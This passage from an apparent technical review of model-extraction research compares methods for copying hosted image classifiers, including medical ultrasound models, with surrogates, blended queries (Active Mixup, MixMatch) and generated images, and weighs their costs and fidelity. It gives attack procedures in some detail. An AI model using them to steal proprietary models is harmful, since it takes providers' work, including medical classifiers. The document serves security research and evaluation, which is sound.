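| ResNet-50 | 80.24 / 81.17 / 71.56 | 45.97 / 34.10 / 44.70 | 58.47 / 35.38 / 44.80 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64 / 83.92 / 75.39 | 51.49 / 29.85 / 36.72 | 74.78 / 53.63 / 56.75 |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38 / 90.49 / 82.31 | 78.51 / 51.49 / 49.70 | 84.78 / 58.20 / 54.22 |
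| ViT-B/16 | 94.12 / 93.79 / 91.10 | 82.76 / 46.57 / 46.79 | 87.67 / 57.91 / 54.72 |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61 / 94.53 / 94.28 | 87.39 / 59.03 / 60.52 | 94.13 / 62.83 / 62.94 |

On CIFAR-10 and Indoor-67, the surrogate copied every ViT more faithfully than any ResNet. This pattern did not fully hold on Caltech-256, where the ResNet-101 classifier was easier to copy than the two smaller ViTs. Raj and Varma conclude that a provider who picks a foundation model for its accuracy also makes the resulting classifier easier to steal.

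On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was more accurate than the classifier it copied in four of seven cases, by almost seven points for ResNet-34. In those cases, a thief who only wanted a working classifier would have been better off with the copy. Each mistake the surrogate corrects also lowers its fidelity, so the low fidelity in the ResNet rows partly reflects how poor those classifiers were.

The advantage also shrinks when the provider trains the whole network instead of only the last layer. Fully trained ResNets reached at least 96.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the surrogate matched ResNet-34 on 93.96% of test images but ViT-B/16 on only 91.06%. On Caltech-256, it copied ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 better than ViT-B/16. It copied the ViTs clearly better only on Indoor-67, with fidelity of 54% to 56%, compared with 41% to 49% for the ResNets. CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 therefore don't really show the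 earlier pattern, although Raj and Varma describe these results as repeating it.

### Why a shared foundation model leaves less to copy

With linear probing, the provider's model has the form

$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,h(x) + b\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features that the public network computes for image $x$, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The provider has trained only $W$ and $b$. ViT-L/16 produces 1,024 features, so a ten-class classifier has 10 × 1,025 = 10,250 private numbers, compared with about 303 million that anyone can download.

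If the user has the same network, only the final layer is left to copy, and Tramèr and colleagues solved this kind of model with algebra. With exact soft labels, 1,025 suitable queries would be enough to recover the layer. Hard labels show only which side of a boundary an image falls on, so with those the user can only approximate it.

Raj and Varma also plotted the networks' features for CIFAR-10 images before the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. The larger ViTs already placed the ten classes in well-separated clusters, while the ResNets' clusters overlapped. They suggest that the final layer of a ViT classifier has little left to do. A few thousand answers are then enough to label the clusters that the user's network already has. Where the clusters overlap, the user has to learn from the answers how the provider's classifier divides them.

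A further test using the same network on both sides supports this explanation. On Indoor-67, a ViT-S/16 copied another ViT-S/16 with 58.73% fidelity, while the much larger ViT-L/16 copied it with 49.70%. On Caltech-256, the figures were 61.23% and 54.22%. Having the right features helped more than having a bigger network. Matching did not help ResNets in the same way. On Caltech-256, a ResNet-18 copied another ResNet-18 with 25.27% fidelity, compared with 46.23% when ViT-L/16 copied it.

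The ViTs' larger pretraining collection can't be the whole reason either, because one ViT in this test was pretrained only on the standard ImageNet photographs. Paired with itself, it still reached 57.91% fidelity on Indoor-67, while the best ResNet pair reached 45.22%. Small differences in these tables mean little, however, because the pairing of ViT-L/16 with itself appears in both tests, and its fidelity differs between them by two points on Indoor-67 and on Caltech-256.

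Users who started from a weaker pretrained model did much worse against the foundation models. A pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with the ViT-B/16 classifier on 25.44% of indoor scenes, compared with 46.79% for the ViT-L/16 surrogate. Against the smaller ResNet classifiers, on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, the ResNet-34 surrogate did as well as the ViT surrogates or better.

The table also shows roughly how much the provider's answers contributed. Only the answers differ between rows, while the user's network, image pool and budget stay the same, and the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 81.17% to 94.53%.

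In the last row, the surrogate and the provider's model are the same network with different final layers. The provider trained its layer on labelled images from the task itself, while the user trained theirs on unrelated photographs labelled with the provider's answers. The surrogate scored lower than the provider's model by 3 points on CIFAR-10, 28 on Indoor-67 and 31 on Caltech-256. Part of the loss comes from the small number of answers, since 4,500 spread over 256 classes is fewer than 18 per class. But the foundation model alone was not enough for the harder tasks.

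Other methods that adapt a public model with little compute have a similar weakness. *StolenLoRA* (2025) deals with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the provider adds a small set of trained weights to a public model. The user starts from a public pretrained model and queries the provider's model with generated images, so the user only has to reproduce the adaptation.

### Two classifiers of medical scans

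General photographs are poor queries for a classifier of ultrasound scans, and patients' scans are usually confidential, but a user may still find public scans of the same kind. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tried copying RadFormer this way. RadFormer is a published classifier for gallbladder cancer, trained on 1,255 ultrasound images from 218 patients, each labelled normal, benign or malignant.

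The user had 64 public ultrasound videos containing 15,800 frames, and half of the videos showed malignant cases. The user could make 5,000 queries, each returning a hard label, which left more than 10,000 frames without a label from the classifier. The training method, QueryWise, also uses these frames.

The user first trains an ordinary surrogate, called the anchor, on the 5,000 answered frames. They then train the final surrogate on all the frames. For an answered frame, the target is a mixture of the provider's hard label and the anchor's probabilities. For an unanswered frame, the targets come from the anchor and from a "teacher", whose weights are a slow running average of the final surrogate's own weights. Writing CE for cross-entropy and KD for a penalty on differing from another model's softened probabilities, the loss is

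$$L = \underbrace{0.6\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{provider}} + 0.4\,\mathrm{KD}_{\text{anchor}}}_{\text{answered frames}} + \underbrace{0.5\,\mathrm{KD}_{\text{teacher}} + 0.5\,\mathrm{KD}_{\text{anchor}}}_{\text{unanswered frames}}.$$

An unanswered frame counts only if the anchor gives its top class a probability above 0.95, which excludes the worst guesses. After each batch, the teacher's weights are updated to a weighted average of their old values (99.9%) and the surrogate's weights (0.1%), so one odd batch can't change the teacher much. The method also corrects for classes that rarely appeared in the provider's answers.

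The next table gives the main results in per cent. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the model or doctor catches, and specificity is the share of cancer-free scans they clear. DeiT is a vision transformer. The two radiologists' scores come from an earlier study.

| | Accuracy | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | 90.16 | – | 92.86 | 90.00 |
| Radiologist A | 70.00 | – | 70.70 | 87.30 |
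| Radiologist B | 68.30 | – | 73.20 | 81.10 |
| ResNet-50, random queries | 66.39 | 71.31 | 61.90 | 85.00 |
| ResNet-50, spread-out queries and QueryWise | 72.95 | 80.33 | 81.00 | 79.00 |
| DeiT, random queries | 71.31 | 74.59 | 78.57 | 81.25 |
| DeiT, random queries and QueryWise | 77.05 | 77.05 | 90.00 | 76.00 |

Raj and colleagues stress that their best surrogate was more accurate than both radiologists, but it also raised more false alarms than either. The test was also small. The models' accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 122 images, so the surrogate's lead over the better radiologist comes to about nine images. The surrogate was still 13 percentage points less accurate than the model it copied.

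The second target, a classifier that sorts lung ultrasound images into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy, was harder to copy. The provider's model was 89.91% accurate. With 5,000 queries from a public collection of 13,032 images, the ordinary surrogate reached 65.97% accuracy and the QueryWise surrogate 63.87%, although the QueryWise surrogate had slightly higher fidelity. It recognised only 33% of the COVID-19 cases, against 83% for the provider's model, so it was not a usable substitute.

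QueryWise did help on most of the photograph collections that Raj and colleagues also tried. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a surrogate trained with 5,000 random queries from 65.89% to 73.07%. They also tested a method that uses only synthetic images, rather than unlabelled images of roughly the right kind. Even with 500,000 queries, a hundred times as many, its surrogate reached only 12.86%, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

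The public videos in the gallbladder experiment came with labels, malignant or non-malignant, which the researchers set aside. They report no network trained on those labels, so the results don't show how much of the surrogate's ability to detect cancer came from the provider's answers. The answers did add the distinction between normal scans and benign disease, which the videos' labels lack.

### SecurityNet: poor copies despite better data

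Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, found that having half of the provider's own training data and full probabilities often gave a copy no better than the 94% accurate one that 5,000 hard labels on unrelated photographs can give. They collected 910 image classifiers that other people had trained and published, and tried to copy 389 of them. Most researchers attack models they trained themselves, which are often not very well trained, and the SecurityNet team wanted to know whether the attacks also work on carefully tuned models.

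Surrogates of small-image classifiers were fairly accurate, keeping on average 95% of the provider's accuracy for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 80% for CIFAR-10. For classifiers of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they kept about half, averaging 36.3% accuracy against the providers' 73.1%. For most ImageNet models above 75% accuracy, the surrogate reached 40% at most. The surrogate of RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million weights, reached 25.6%.

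The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Raj and Varma | Raj and colleagues | SecurityNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's images | General photographs | Public scans of the same kind | Half of the provider's own training set |
| Queries | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 for CIFAR-10, about 640,000 for ImageNet |
| Answers | Hard labels | Hard labels | Full probabilities |
| Surrogate | Mainly ViT-L/16, pretrained | ResNet-50, DeiT and others, pretrained | ResNet-18, apparently not pretrained |
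| Passes through the data | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Classes | 10, 67 or 256 | 3 | 10 to 1,000 |

The SecurityNet user had better data, a larger query budget and more detailed answers, so none of these can explain the poor copies. That leaves the difficulty of the task and the surrogate. *SecurityNet* hints at the surrogate. Its copies of bird classifiers were much worse than those in *Knockoff Nets*, and it attributes the difference to the ImageNet weights from which both models in the earlier study started.

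Training probably also matters. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet with the true labels classifies about 70% of the test images correctly, so a score of 36% or 25% is far below what the network can reach. When the researchers replaced ResNet-18 with a larger network, accuracy fell by an average of 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. The larger network seems to have had too little training, though the researchers take the drop as evidence against the usual advice to choose a complex surrogate. They criticise other researchers for training target models with a single untuned recipe, but their own surrogates seem open to the same objection.

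Among SecurityNet's ImageNet classifiers, more accurate provider models yielded worse copies (a correlation of −0.84), whereas Raj and Varma's surrogate copied the most accurate classifiers best. The surrogate's starting point would explain both results. If the user's network is already as capable as the provider's, it has only the last step to learn, and a better provider model gives it cleaner labels. A small network trained from scratch has to learn everything from the provider's answers, so it has more to learn when the provider's model is more sophisticated.

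SecurityNet therefore doesn't show that large modern classifiers are safe from a well-equipped user. Rerunning the ImageNet test with an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate wouldn't settle the question either, because that surrogate could already perform the same task as the provider's model before the first query. The study does measure well what a user can achieve with suitable images but no suitable model.

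SecurityNet also measures how much unsuitable images reduce a surrogate's accuracy. When 100,000 ImageNet photographs replaced the provider's own images, surrogate accuracy fell by an average of 19.0% for CIFAR-10, 27.8% for SVHN, 41.7% for CIFAR-100 and 21.4% for birds. In the bird test, the copy was worse even though the user had about twenty times as many images as before, including some of birds.

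### The sceptical argument: only the labels are free

If good copies depend on good data, the user may not gain much from the provider. Researchers who study model extraction usually claim or assume that it saves the user the cost of both collecting and labelling data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that most successful attacks implicitly rely on the user being able to draw inputs from the provider's own data distribution. Such a user already has the data, which is the harder part to obtain, and needs the provider's model only to label it.

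The argument is easy to put in figures. Suppose it costs $c_d$ to collect an input, $c_h$ to have a person label it and $c_q$ to query it, and that $n$ inputs are enough to train a good classifier. Training from scratch costs $n(c_d + c_h)$ and extraction costs $n(c_d + c_q)$, so the user saves

$$n(c_h - c_q).$$

A user who already has similar data doesn't need to pay to collect it, so copying a classifier saves only on labelling. If a label for an everyday photograph costs four cents and queries cost $2 per thousand, copying with 10,000 queries saves $380. Few people would risk a lawsuit or a banned account for that. Because labelling is cheap, Shafran and colleagues also see little practical reason to extract a model for a user who wants an equally capable one on a fixed budget.

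They tested the premise on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They varied the share of the provider's training data that the user held, and compared surrogates trained on the provider's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels. The user's initial data mattered more than any other factor they examined, including the attack policy (the rule for choosing queries). Soft labels helped most when the user had little data.

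The surrogate in *Attackers Can Do Better* that was more accurate than the model it copied fits this account well. The answers it learned from were nearly all true labels, and anyone who downloads CIFAR-10 gets the same labels with the pictures, so the user could probably have done as well without sending any queries.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that current evaluations attribute to the attack policy results that come from the user's prior knowledge. They propose a benchmark that scores the policy separately from the data the user started with. Even without a new benchmark, researchers could add a simple control to any extraction experiment by training the same network, from the same starting weights, on the same images with their true labels. If that network is as good as the surrogate, the provider's answers only saved the user some labelling. None of the three experiments above reports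 such a control.

### Where the labels are worth stealing

Medical labels can be expensive, and Shafran and colleagues accept them as an exception. A radiologist who spent one minute on each of 5,000 scans would need 83 hours to label them. The formula still holds, but $c_h$ becomes its largest term. The gallbladder study describes a user in this position, who could download the scans for free but needed expensive diagnoses. Other specialist labels, such as those that need a laboratory test or a lawyer's reading of a contract, should affect the calculation in the same way.

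The user's data also need not come from the provider's distribution. Raj and Varma's user copied a CIFAR-10 classifier to within about three points of its accuracy using unrelated photographs that cost nothing to collect. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) describes an attack that copies a model that writes radiology reports, without access to the kind of data the provider used. The attack alters the user's images to bring them closer to medical images and uses another model to enrich the reports. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that includes experiments, surrogates also recovered useful behaviour from a model whose training data differed markedly from the queries.

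This reply is only partly convincing. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, the subjects of CIFAR-10, and the user's network had been trained on millions of photographs before the attack began, so its pretrained weights already supplied prior knowledge. On indoor scenes, where the photographs suited the task less well, the same surrogate fell 28 points short. For everyday images, the sceptics seem to be right that a thief gains little, since anyone with the data and network to make an excellent copy could usually train an excellent classifier without copying one.

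The cost argument is much weaker when the user wants fidelity, a case that Shafran and colleagues leave out of scope. True labels can help train an accurate network, but they don't show where a particular hosted model makes mistakes. Someone who wants to find inputs that fool the provider's model, or to study its errors, can't buy that information from a labelling firm.

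## Mixup in the queries: sending blended images to the provider

A user with too few images can make more by blending the ones they have and sending the blends to the provider. A hosted classifier will label a blend of a horse and a ship like any other input, so the user doesn't have to guess the label. *Neural Networks Are More Productive Teachers Than Human Raters* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in an extraction method called Active Mixup. The paper presents the method as knowledge distillation with few images, but its user sees only the model's answers, as a customer of a hosted service would.

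### How Active Mixup works

The user starts with a small set of unlabelled images and takes these steps:

1. Send the original images to the provider's model and train a first surrogate on the soft labels.
2. Blend every pair of originals in eleven proportions, from λ = 0.3 to λ = 0.7 in steps of 0.04. A thousand originals make 499,500 pairs, and so about 5.5 million blends.
3. Run the surrogate on all the blends, and keep from each pair only the blend on which it is least confident.
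4. Send the least confident of these to the provider's model, as many as the budget allows.
5. Train a new surrogate on all the answers so far, then go back to step 3 or stop.

Only steps 1 and 4 use queries, because the user screens the blends with their own network. The surrogate's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. With $g_k$ again standing for the surrogate's probability for class $k$, the score of a pair is

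$$C(x_i,x_j)=\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{k}\ g_k\big(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j\big),$$

and the user queries the pairs with the lowest scores. The limit of one blend per pair keeps out near-copies, such as blends of the same two photographs at λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.54.

The provider's answer to a blended image can differ sharply from a blend of the two original labels. In one test, Wang and colleagues blended photographs of a hockey arena and a golf course from Places365, a large collection of scene images. At λ = 0.46, the provider's model chose "baseball field". Blending the original labels would have split most of the probability between hockey arena and golf course.

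### Results with a few thousand images

The next table compares Active Mixup, run for one round of selection, with a surrogate trained on the provider's answers to its entire training set. Accuracies are percentages.

| Task | Provider's accuracy | Active Mixup: originals | Active Mixup: queries | Active Mixup: accuracy | Whole training set: queries | Whole training set: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
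| MNIST | 99.29 | 2,000 | 24,000 | 98.74 | 60,000 | 99.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.80 | 2,000 | 48,000 | 80.90 | 60,000 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.07 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 74.60 | 50,000 | 80.01 |
| Places365 | 53.69 | 80,000 | 480,000 | 45.71 | 1,800,000 | 49.01 |

On CIFAR-10, the Active Mixup user had only 2,000 photographs, 4% as many, and sent 80% as many queries. The copy was 5.41 points less accurate, which is a good result with so few photographs, but the method saved few queries.

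The Fashion-MNIST result is weaker than it looks. Two later papers trained smaller surrogates on 2,000 original images and the provider's answers to them, without any blends. *Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports 83.87% with this approach, and *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports 80.76%. Their training recipes differ from Active Mixup's, so the comparison is loose, but tens of thousands of blended queries seem to have added very little on this task.

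### How many queries replace a photograph

Wang and colleagues also copied a stronger CIFAR-10 classifier, a VGG-16 with 93.31% accuracy, and varied both the number of photographs and the number of blends. With 500 photographs and no blends, the surrogate reached 44.72%. Adding 160,000 blends of the same 500 photographs raised this to 86.56%. (Five hundred photographs make only 124,750 pairs, so some pairs must have supplied more than one blend, despite the rule.)

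Their results include six ways of reaching roughly the same accuracy:

| Photographs | Blends | Total queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 86.89% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 86.56% |
| 4,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 86.29% |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 42,000 | 86.06% |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 81,000 | 86.53% |
| 500 | 160,000 | 160,500 | 86.56% |

The user with 500 photographs needs ten times as many queries as the user with 16,000. Blends can therefore make up for missing photographs, but they don't save queries for someone who has plenty.

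As Wang and colleagues point out, a user who halves the number of photographs can keep about the same accuracy by doubling the number of blends. In the five rows with blends, the number of photographs $r$ times the number of blends is always 80 million, so the total number of queries is

$$q(r) = r + \frac{80{,}000{,}000}{r}.$$

This is smallest, at about 17,900 queries, when $r$ is about 8,900. Even the best mixture on this curve needs more queries than sending 16,000 photographs alone.

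The number of extra queries needed to replace each photograph rises steeply as the number of photographs falls. Going from 16,000 photographs to 8,000 requires 2,000 extra queries, or a quarter of a query for each photograph saved. Going from 1,000 to 500 requires 79,500, or 159 per photograph. At $2 per thousand queries, that is about 32 cents. A user might pay this to avoid obtaining another patient's scan, but probably not to avoid finding another picture of a cat. A provider that looks for unusual queries might also notice so many blended images.

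Photographs also improved the surrogate more than blends did when the number of queries was limited. The surrogate reached 83.61% accuracy with 8,000 photographs and no blends, but only 81.76% with 4,000 photographs and 5,000 blends, which took a thousand more queries. Blends become useful again when the user has no photographs left to send but can still make queries. With all 16,000 photographs, the first 5,000 blends added only 0.16 points, but 160,000 blends raised accuracy from 86.89% to 91.51%, less than two points below the provider's model.

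Making up for fewer photographs took more blends on Places365, although Wang and colleagues describe the trend as similar. With 80,000 photographs and 100,000 blends, the surrogate reached 43.52%. With 40,000 photographs, it needed 400,000 blends to reach 43.42%, so halving the photographs meant quadrupling the blends rather than doubling them. Places365 has 365 classes and much larger pictures, which may make it harder for blends to replace photographs.

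Wang and colleagues don't report results for any of these tests from a surrogate trained on the same photographs with blending only after the queries, as in MixMatch, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depended on the extra queries.

### Does it matter which blends the user sends?

To test the selection step, Wang and colleagues started from 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and chose 10,000 blends in each of ten rounds, retraining the surrogate each time. They report that 80,000 selected blends gave the surrogate 86.76% accuracy, about the same as 160,000 random ones. With 40,000 selected blends it reached 84.2%, compared with 85.18% for 80,000 random blends. On these figures, selection cuts the number of queries needed by close to half.

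However, the 85.18% reported for random blends is identical to the figure in the paper's main table for 80,000 blends selected in a single round. The researchers may therefore have compared ten rounds of selection with one round, not with random choice. If so, the gain would come from updating the surrogate between rounds. A single round can't be very selective here anyway, since 80,000 blends would use nearly two-thirds of the available pairs.

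Limiting the queries to one blend per pair of images made a clearer difference. Without this limit, choosing the blends with the lowest confidence scores produced worse surrogates than choosing at random, because the user used queries on near-duplicates.

### Blending unrelated photographs

The images in these tests came from the provider's training collection. In a harder test against the same VGG-16, Wang and colleagues gave the user 2,000 images from CIFAR-100, excluding any that belonged to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

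| Blends | Originals from CIFAR-10 | Originals from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81.27% | 64.10% |
| 20,000 | 84.19% | 71.39% |
| 40,000 | 86.06% | 77.89% |
| 80,000 | 87.89% | 83.03% |

The gap shrank from 17 points at 10,000 blends to almost five at 80,000. Wang and colleagues call the results at 80,000 about the same, but the gap is still too large for that. The copy kept most of its accuracy even though the user had no pictures of the ten classes. CIFAR-100 contains closely related classes, such as wolves and buses, which makes this a little less remarkable. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists merging two images into one among the ways to get more out of unrelated data.

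*Stealing Knowledge from Protected Deep Neural Networks Using Composite Unlabeled Data* (Mosafi, David and Netanyahu, 2019) had already tested blends of unrelated photographs, using only hard labels for them. The researchers shrank about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10's image size and used them to copy a classifier that was 90.48% accurate. Without blending, the surrogate reached 87.46% accuracy on hard labels and 89.10% on soft labels. With blends, it reached 89.59% on hard labels alone. The researchers concluded that a provider can't protect a model by hiding its probabilities.

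The surrogates in that comparison learned from very different numbers of answers. The two trained without blends used one fixed set of about 1.2 million. For the third, Mosafi and colleagues made a million new blends for every pass through the data. The 100 passes they plot would therefore take 100 million queries, which would cost at least $100,000 at the $1 to $2 per thousand that Orekondy and colleagues reported. Both the blends and having about eighty times as many answers may have helped the third surrogate.

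### What accuracy leaves open

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and the ratio of the surrogate's accuracy to the provider's. They did not measure fidelity, and one can't work it out from their figures. If the provider's model has accuracy $a$ and the surrogate has accuracy $s$, their fidelity can lie anywhere in the range

$$a+s-1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1-|a-s|.$$

The lower limit applies when the two models never misclassify the same image. The upper limit applies when their mistakes overlap as much as possible and they give the same wrong answers. For the VGG-16 and the surrogate made from 500 photographs, the limits are 79.87% and 93.25%.

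The classifiers were also small or old even in 2020, and included AlexNet and LeNet-5, which dates from the 1990s. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the surrogate in the tests on small images had the same architecture as the provider's model, which a real customer would seldom know. These limitations don't disprove the trade-off between photographs and queries, but the number of queries needed to replace a photograph could be quite different for a modern classifier and a pretrained surrogate.

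### Do blends fall near class boundaries?

Researchers often justify blended queries by arguing that they show where the provider's model switches from one class to another. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose the model labels one image "horse" and another "ship", and let

$$d(\lambda) = f_{\text{horse}}\big(\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2\big) - f_{\text{ship}}\big(\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2\big).$$

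The blend is the horse at λ = 1, where $d$ is positive, and the ship at λ = 0, where $d$ is negative. The probabilities change continuously with the image, so $d$ must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, either horse and ship tie for the highest probability or a third class has a higher one, so the line between the two images crosses at least one boundary.

The crossing could be anywhere along the line, so a blend in a random proportion may land far from it. If both images show horses, there may be no crossing.

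*SCME* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how close blends come. The user in this study has no images and trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into pictures. The training favours pictures that differ from one another and cover all the classes. The user then blends random pairs of generated pictures, sends the blends to the provider's model and trains the surrogate to give the same answers.

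Liu and colleagues added up the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities over 10,000 generated pictures. A gap of 0 means the picture is exactly on a boundary, and a gap of 1 means the classifier gives one class all the probability. Blending lowered the total from 9,469.7 to 8,717.2, or from 0.947 to 0.872 per picture. The blends were closer to the boundaries, but the classifier still labeled most of them with high confidence. With pictures from a rival generator, blending lowered the average only from 0.915 to 0.901.

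Active Mixup searches for the mixing proportion λ at which the surrogate's prediction is least certain. It avoids values below 0.3 or above 0.7, where one image dominates the blend.

Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without Mixup, and then without the part of the generator's training that makes its images differ from one another. Both versions did worse than the full method in accuracy and in fooling the provider's model. They present these results only as curves over training, without final figures, so it is hard to judge how much Mixup contributed.

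### Fooling the provider's model is not the same as copying it

SCME's main results measure how often adversarial examples made with the surrogate fool the provider's model. With hard labels and at most 100,000 queries, one standard attack on CIFAR-10 images succeeded 91.56% of the time while changing each pixel by no more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Any wrong class counted as a success. When Liu and colleagues tried to make the provider's model give a particular wrong class, the same method succeeded only 14.76% of the time. On MNIST, the success rates were 74.51% for any wrong class and 9.96% for a particular one. With ten classes, errors spread randomly over the nine wrong ones would hit the chosen class about a tenth of the time, so the MNIST surrogate apparently did not help predict which mistake the provider's model would make.

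A faithful copy should do better than that. If the two models had the same decision boundaries, an image altered until the surrogate classified it as a truck would usually be classified as a truck by the provider's model too. The high success rates therefore show either that the two models share weak spots or that the provider's model easily misclassifies altered images. They don't show that the models agree on ordinary images, and Liu and colleagues give no fidelity figures that would show whether they do.

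### Generated images instead of blends

Later work has mostly looked for a better substitute for missing photographs than blends. Nguyen and colleagues objected that Active Mixup needs a huge pool of candidates and repeated retraining. They made 40,000 synthetic images from 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, without selecting among them, and trained the surrogate once. They replaced blends with λ close to 0 or 1, which are nearly copies of an original, with pictures from a generator trained on the same photographs.

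Without synthetic images, their surrogate reached 58.96% accuracy. Adding blended images raised this to 71.67%, adding generated images raised it to 70.63%, and adding both raised it to 74.10%. Most of the improvement came from having the provider label many more images, whether blended or generated. With the same architecture as Active Mixup, their surrogate reached 76.17%, compared with 74.60% for Active Mixup, though the classifier they copied was a percentage point more accurate than the one Active Mixup copied.

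Vo and colleagues dropped blends, arguing that they are either too close to the originals or too unrealistic to be much use. They trained a generator on the 2,000 photographs and used the provider's answers to guide it. When the provider's model classified a generated picture confidently, they added it to the photographs as an example of what the generator should produce. The surrogate reached 78.07%, again with 2,000 photographs and 40,000 synthetic images.

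This result doesn't clearly show an improvement over Active Mixup. The classifier that Vo and colleagues copied was 90.05% accurate, against 83.07% in the earlier test. They also queried it throughout the generator's training, and their published settings seem to imply at least several hundred thousand queries on top of the 40,000. A surrogate half as wide still reached 75.59% with an ordinary generator trained without the provider's answers, so much of the benefit may not need those extra queries.

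A user can now use a public generator instead of training one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, generated images from the class names and trained a surrogate on them. Before sending any queries, the surrogate classified 80.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It reached about 81.5% after 5,000 hard-label queries and 87.86% after 200,000, compared with about 93% for the provider's model. The first 5,000 answers added only about one percentage point, which fits the sceptical view that much of a copy's accuracy comes from what the user already has.

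Generated images can still benefit from augmentation. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, copied an 88.7%-accurate CIFAR-10 classifier using 250 generated images per class. They then added random noise to some of these images, gradually increasing it until the provider's model classified them differently, and kept the noisy versions from before the change. Like Mixup, this method aims to explore the space near a class boundary, but it uses only one image at a time.

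The noisy images raised the surrogate's accuracy from 67.2% to 80.6% and its fidelity from 68.0% to 80.7%. Fidelity also rose on the other four tasks, for example from 80.4% to 89.2% on photographs of skin cancer and from 71.4% to 80.3% on film reviews.

For CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues added 6,000 noisy images per class, 60,000 in all, and queried the provider's model with each one. They don't compare these with 60,000 queries of another kind, such as blends or more generated images. The result shows that augmented queries can raise both fidelity and accuracy, but it doesn't show that they do so because they are close to the decision boundary.

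Some of the newest extraction research still uses blending, but does it after the queries. *Dagger* (2026) copies classifiers of graphs, which are networks of linked items such as accounts or documents. It blends the surrogate's internal representations of two items from different classes, and their hard labels in the same proportion, with every λ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

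## Mixup in the surrogate's training: the MixMatch experiments

A user who blends images after querying doesn't pay for the blends, but has to label them without the provider's help. The main experiments of this kind use *MixMatch*, a training method that Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) designed for semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In extraction, the labelled examples are the images the provider's model has labelled, and the unlabelled ones are images the user has but hasn't sent. QueryWise, the method from the medical tests, also trained on unlabelled images, but did not blend them.

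### How MixMatch works

MixMatch trains on small batches, each with as many unanswered images as answered ones. It handles each batch in five steps:

1. Alter the images slightly at random, by cropping or flipping them. Make one altered copy of each answered image and two of each unanswered one.
2. Run the current surrogate on both copies of each unanswered image and average the two predictions.
3. Sharpen the average, which raises the likeliest class and lowers the unlikely ones. The result is the guessed label for both copies.
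4. Pool all the copies and blend each one with a random partner from the pool.
5. Adjust the surrogate's weights to fit the blends.

With $\bar q_k$ for the average probability of class $k$, the sharpened guess is

$$q_k = \frac{\bar q_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar q_j^{\,1/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls the strength of the sharpening. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $T$ approaches 0 the top class's probability approaches 1. Berthelot and colleagues used 0.5, which means squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

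The blending is ordinary Mixup with one change. MixMatch replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda' = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, so the first image always makes up at least half of the blend. Each blend then counts as answered or unanswered according to its first image. If $A$ and $U$ are the two groups of blends, $p$ and $q$ their blended labels, $g$ the surrogate and $K$ the number of classes, the loss is

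$$L = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(x,p)\in A}\mathrm{CE}\big(p, g(x)\big) + \frac{\mu}{K|U|}\sum_{(x,q)\in U}\lVert q-g(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The second term uses squared error because it is bounded, so a badly wrong guess harms training less than it would under cross-entropy. The weight $\mu$ rises gradually over the first 16,000 training steps, which limits the effect of the early, poor guesses.

Suppose the classes are cat, fox and dog, and the surrogate gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the two copies of an unanswered photograph. The average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Squaring gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives a sharpened guess of about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Say the random partner is a photograph that the provider's model has labelled "dog", and $\lambda'$ is 0.8. The blended label is

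$$0.8\,(0.78,\ 0.20,\ 0.02) + 0.2\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) \approx (0.62,\ 0.16,\ 0.22).$$

Only the dog's share of this label came from the provider. The rest is the surrogate's own opinion, made more confident.

### Copying two classifiers with as few as 250 queries

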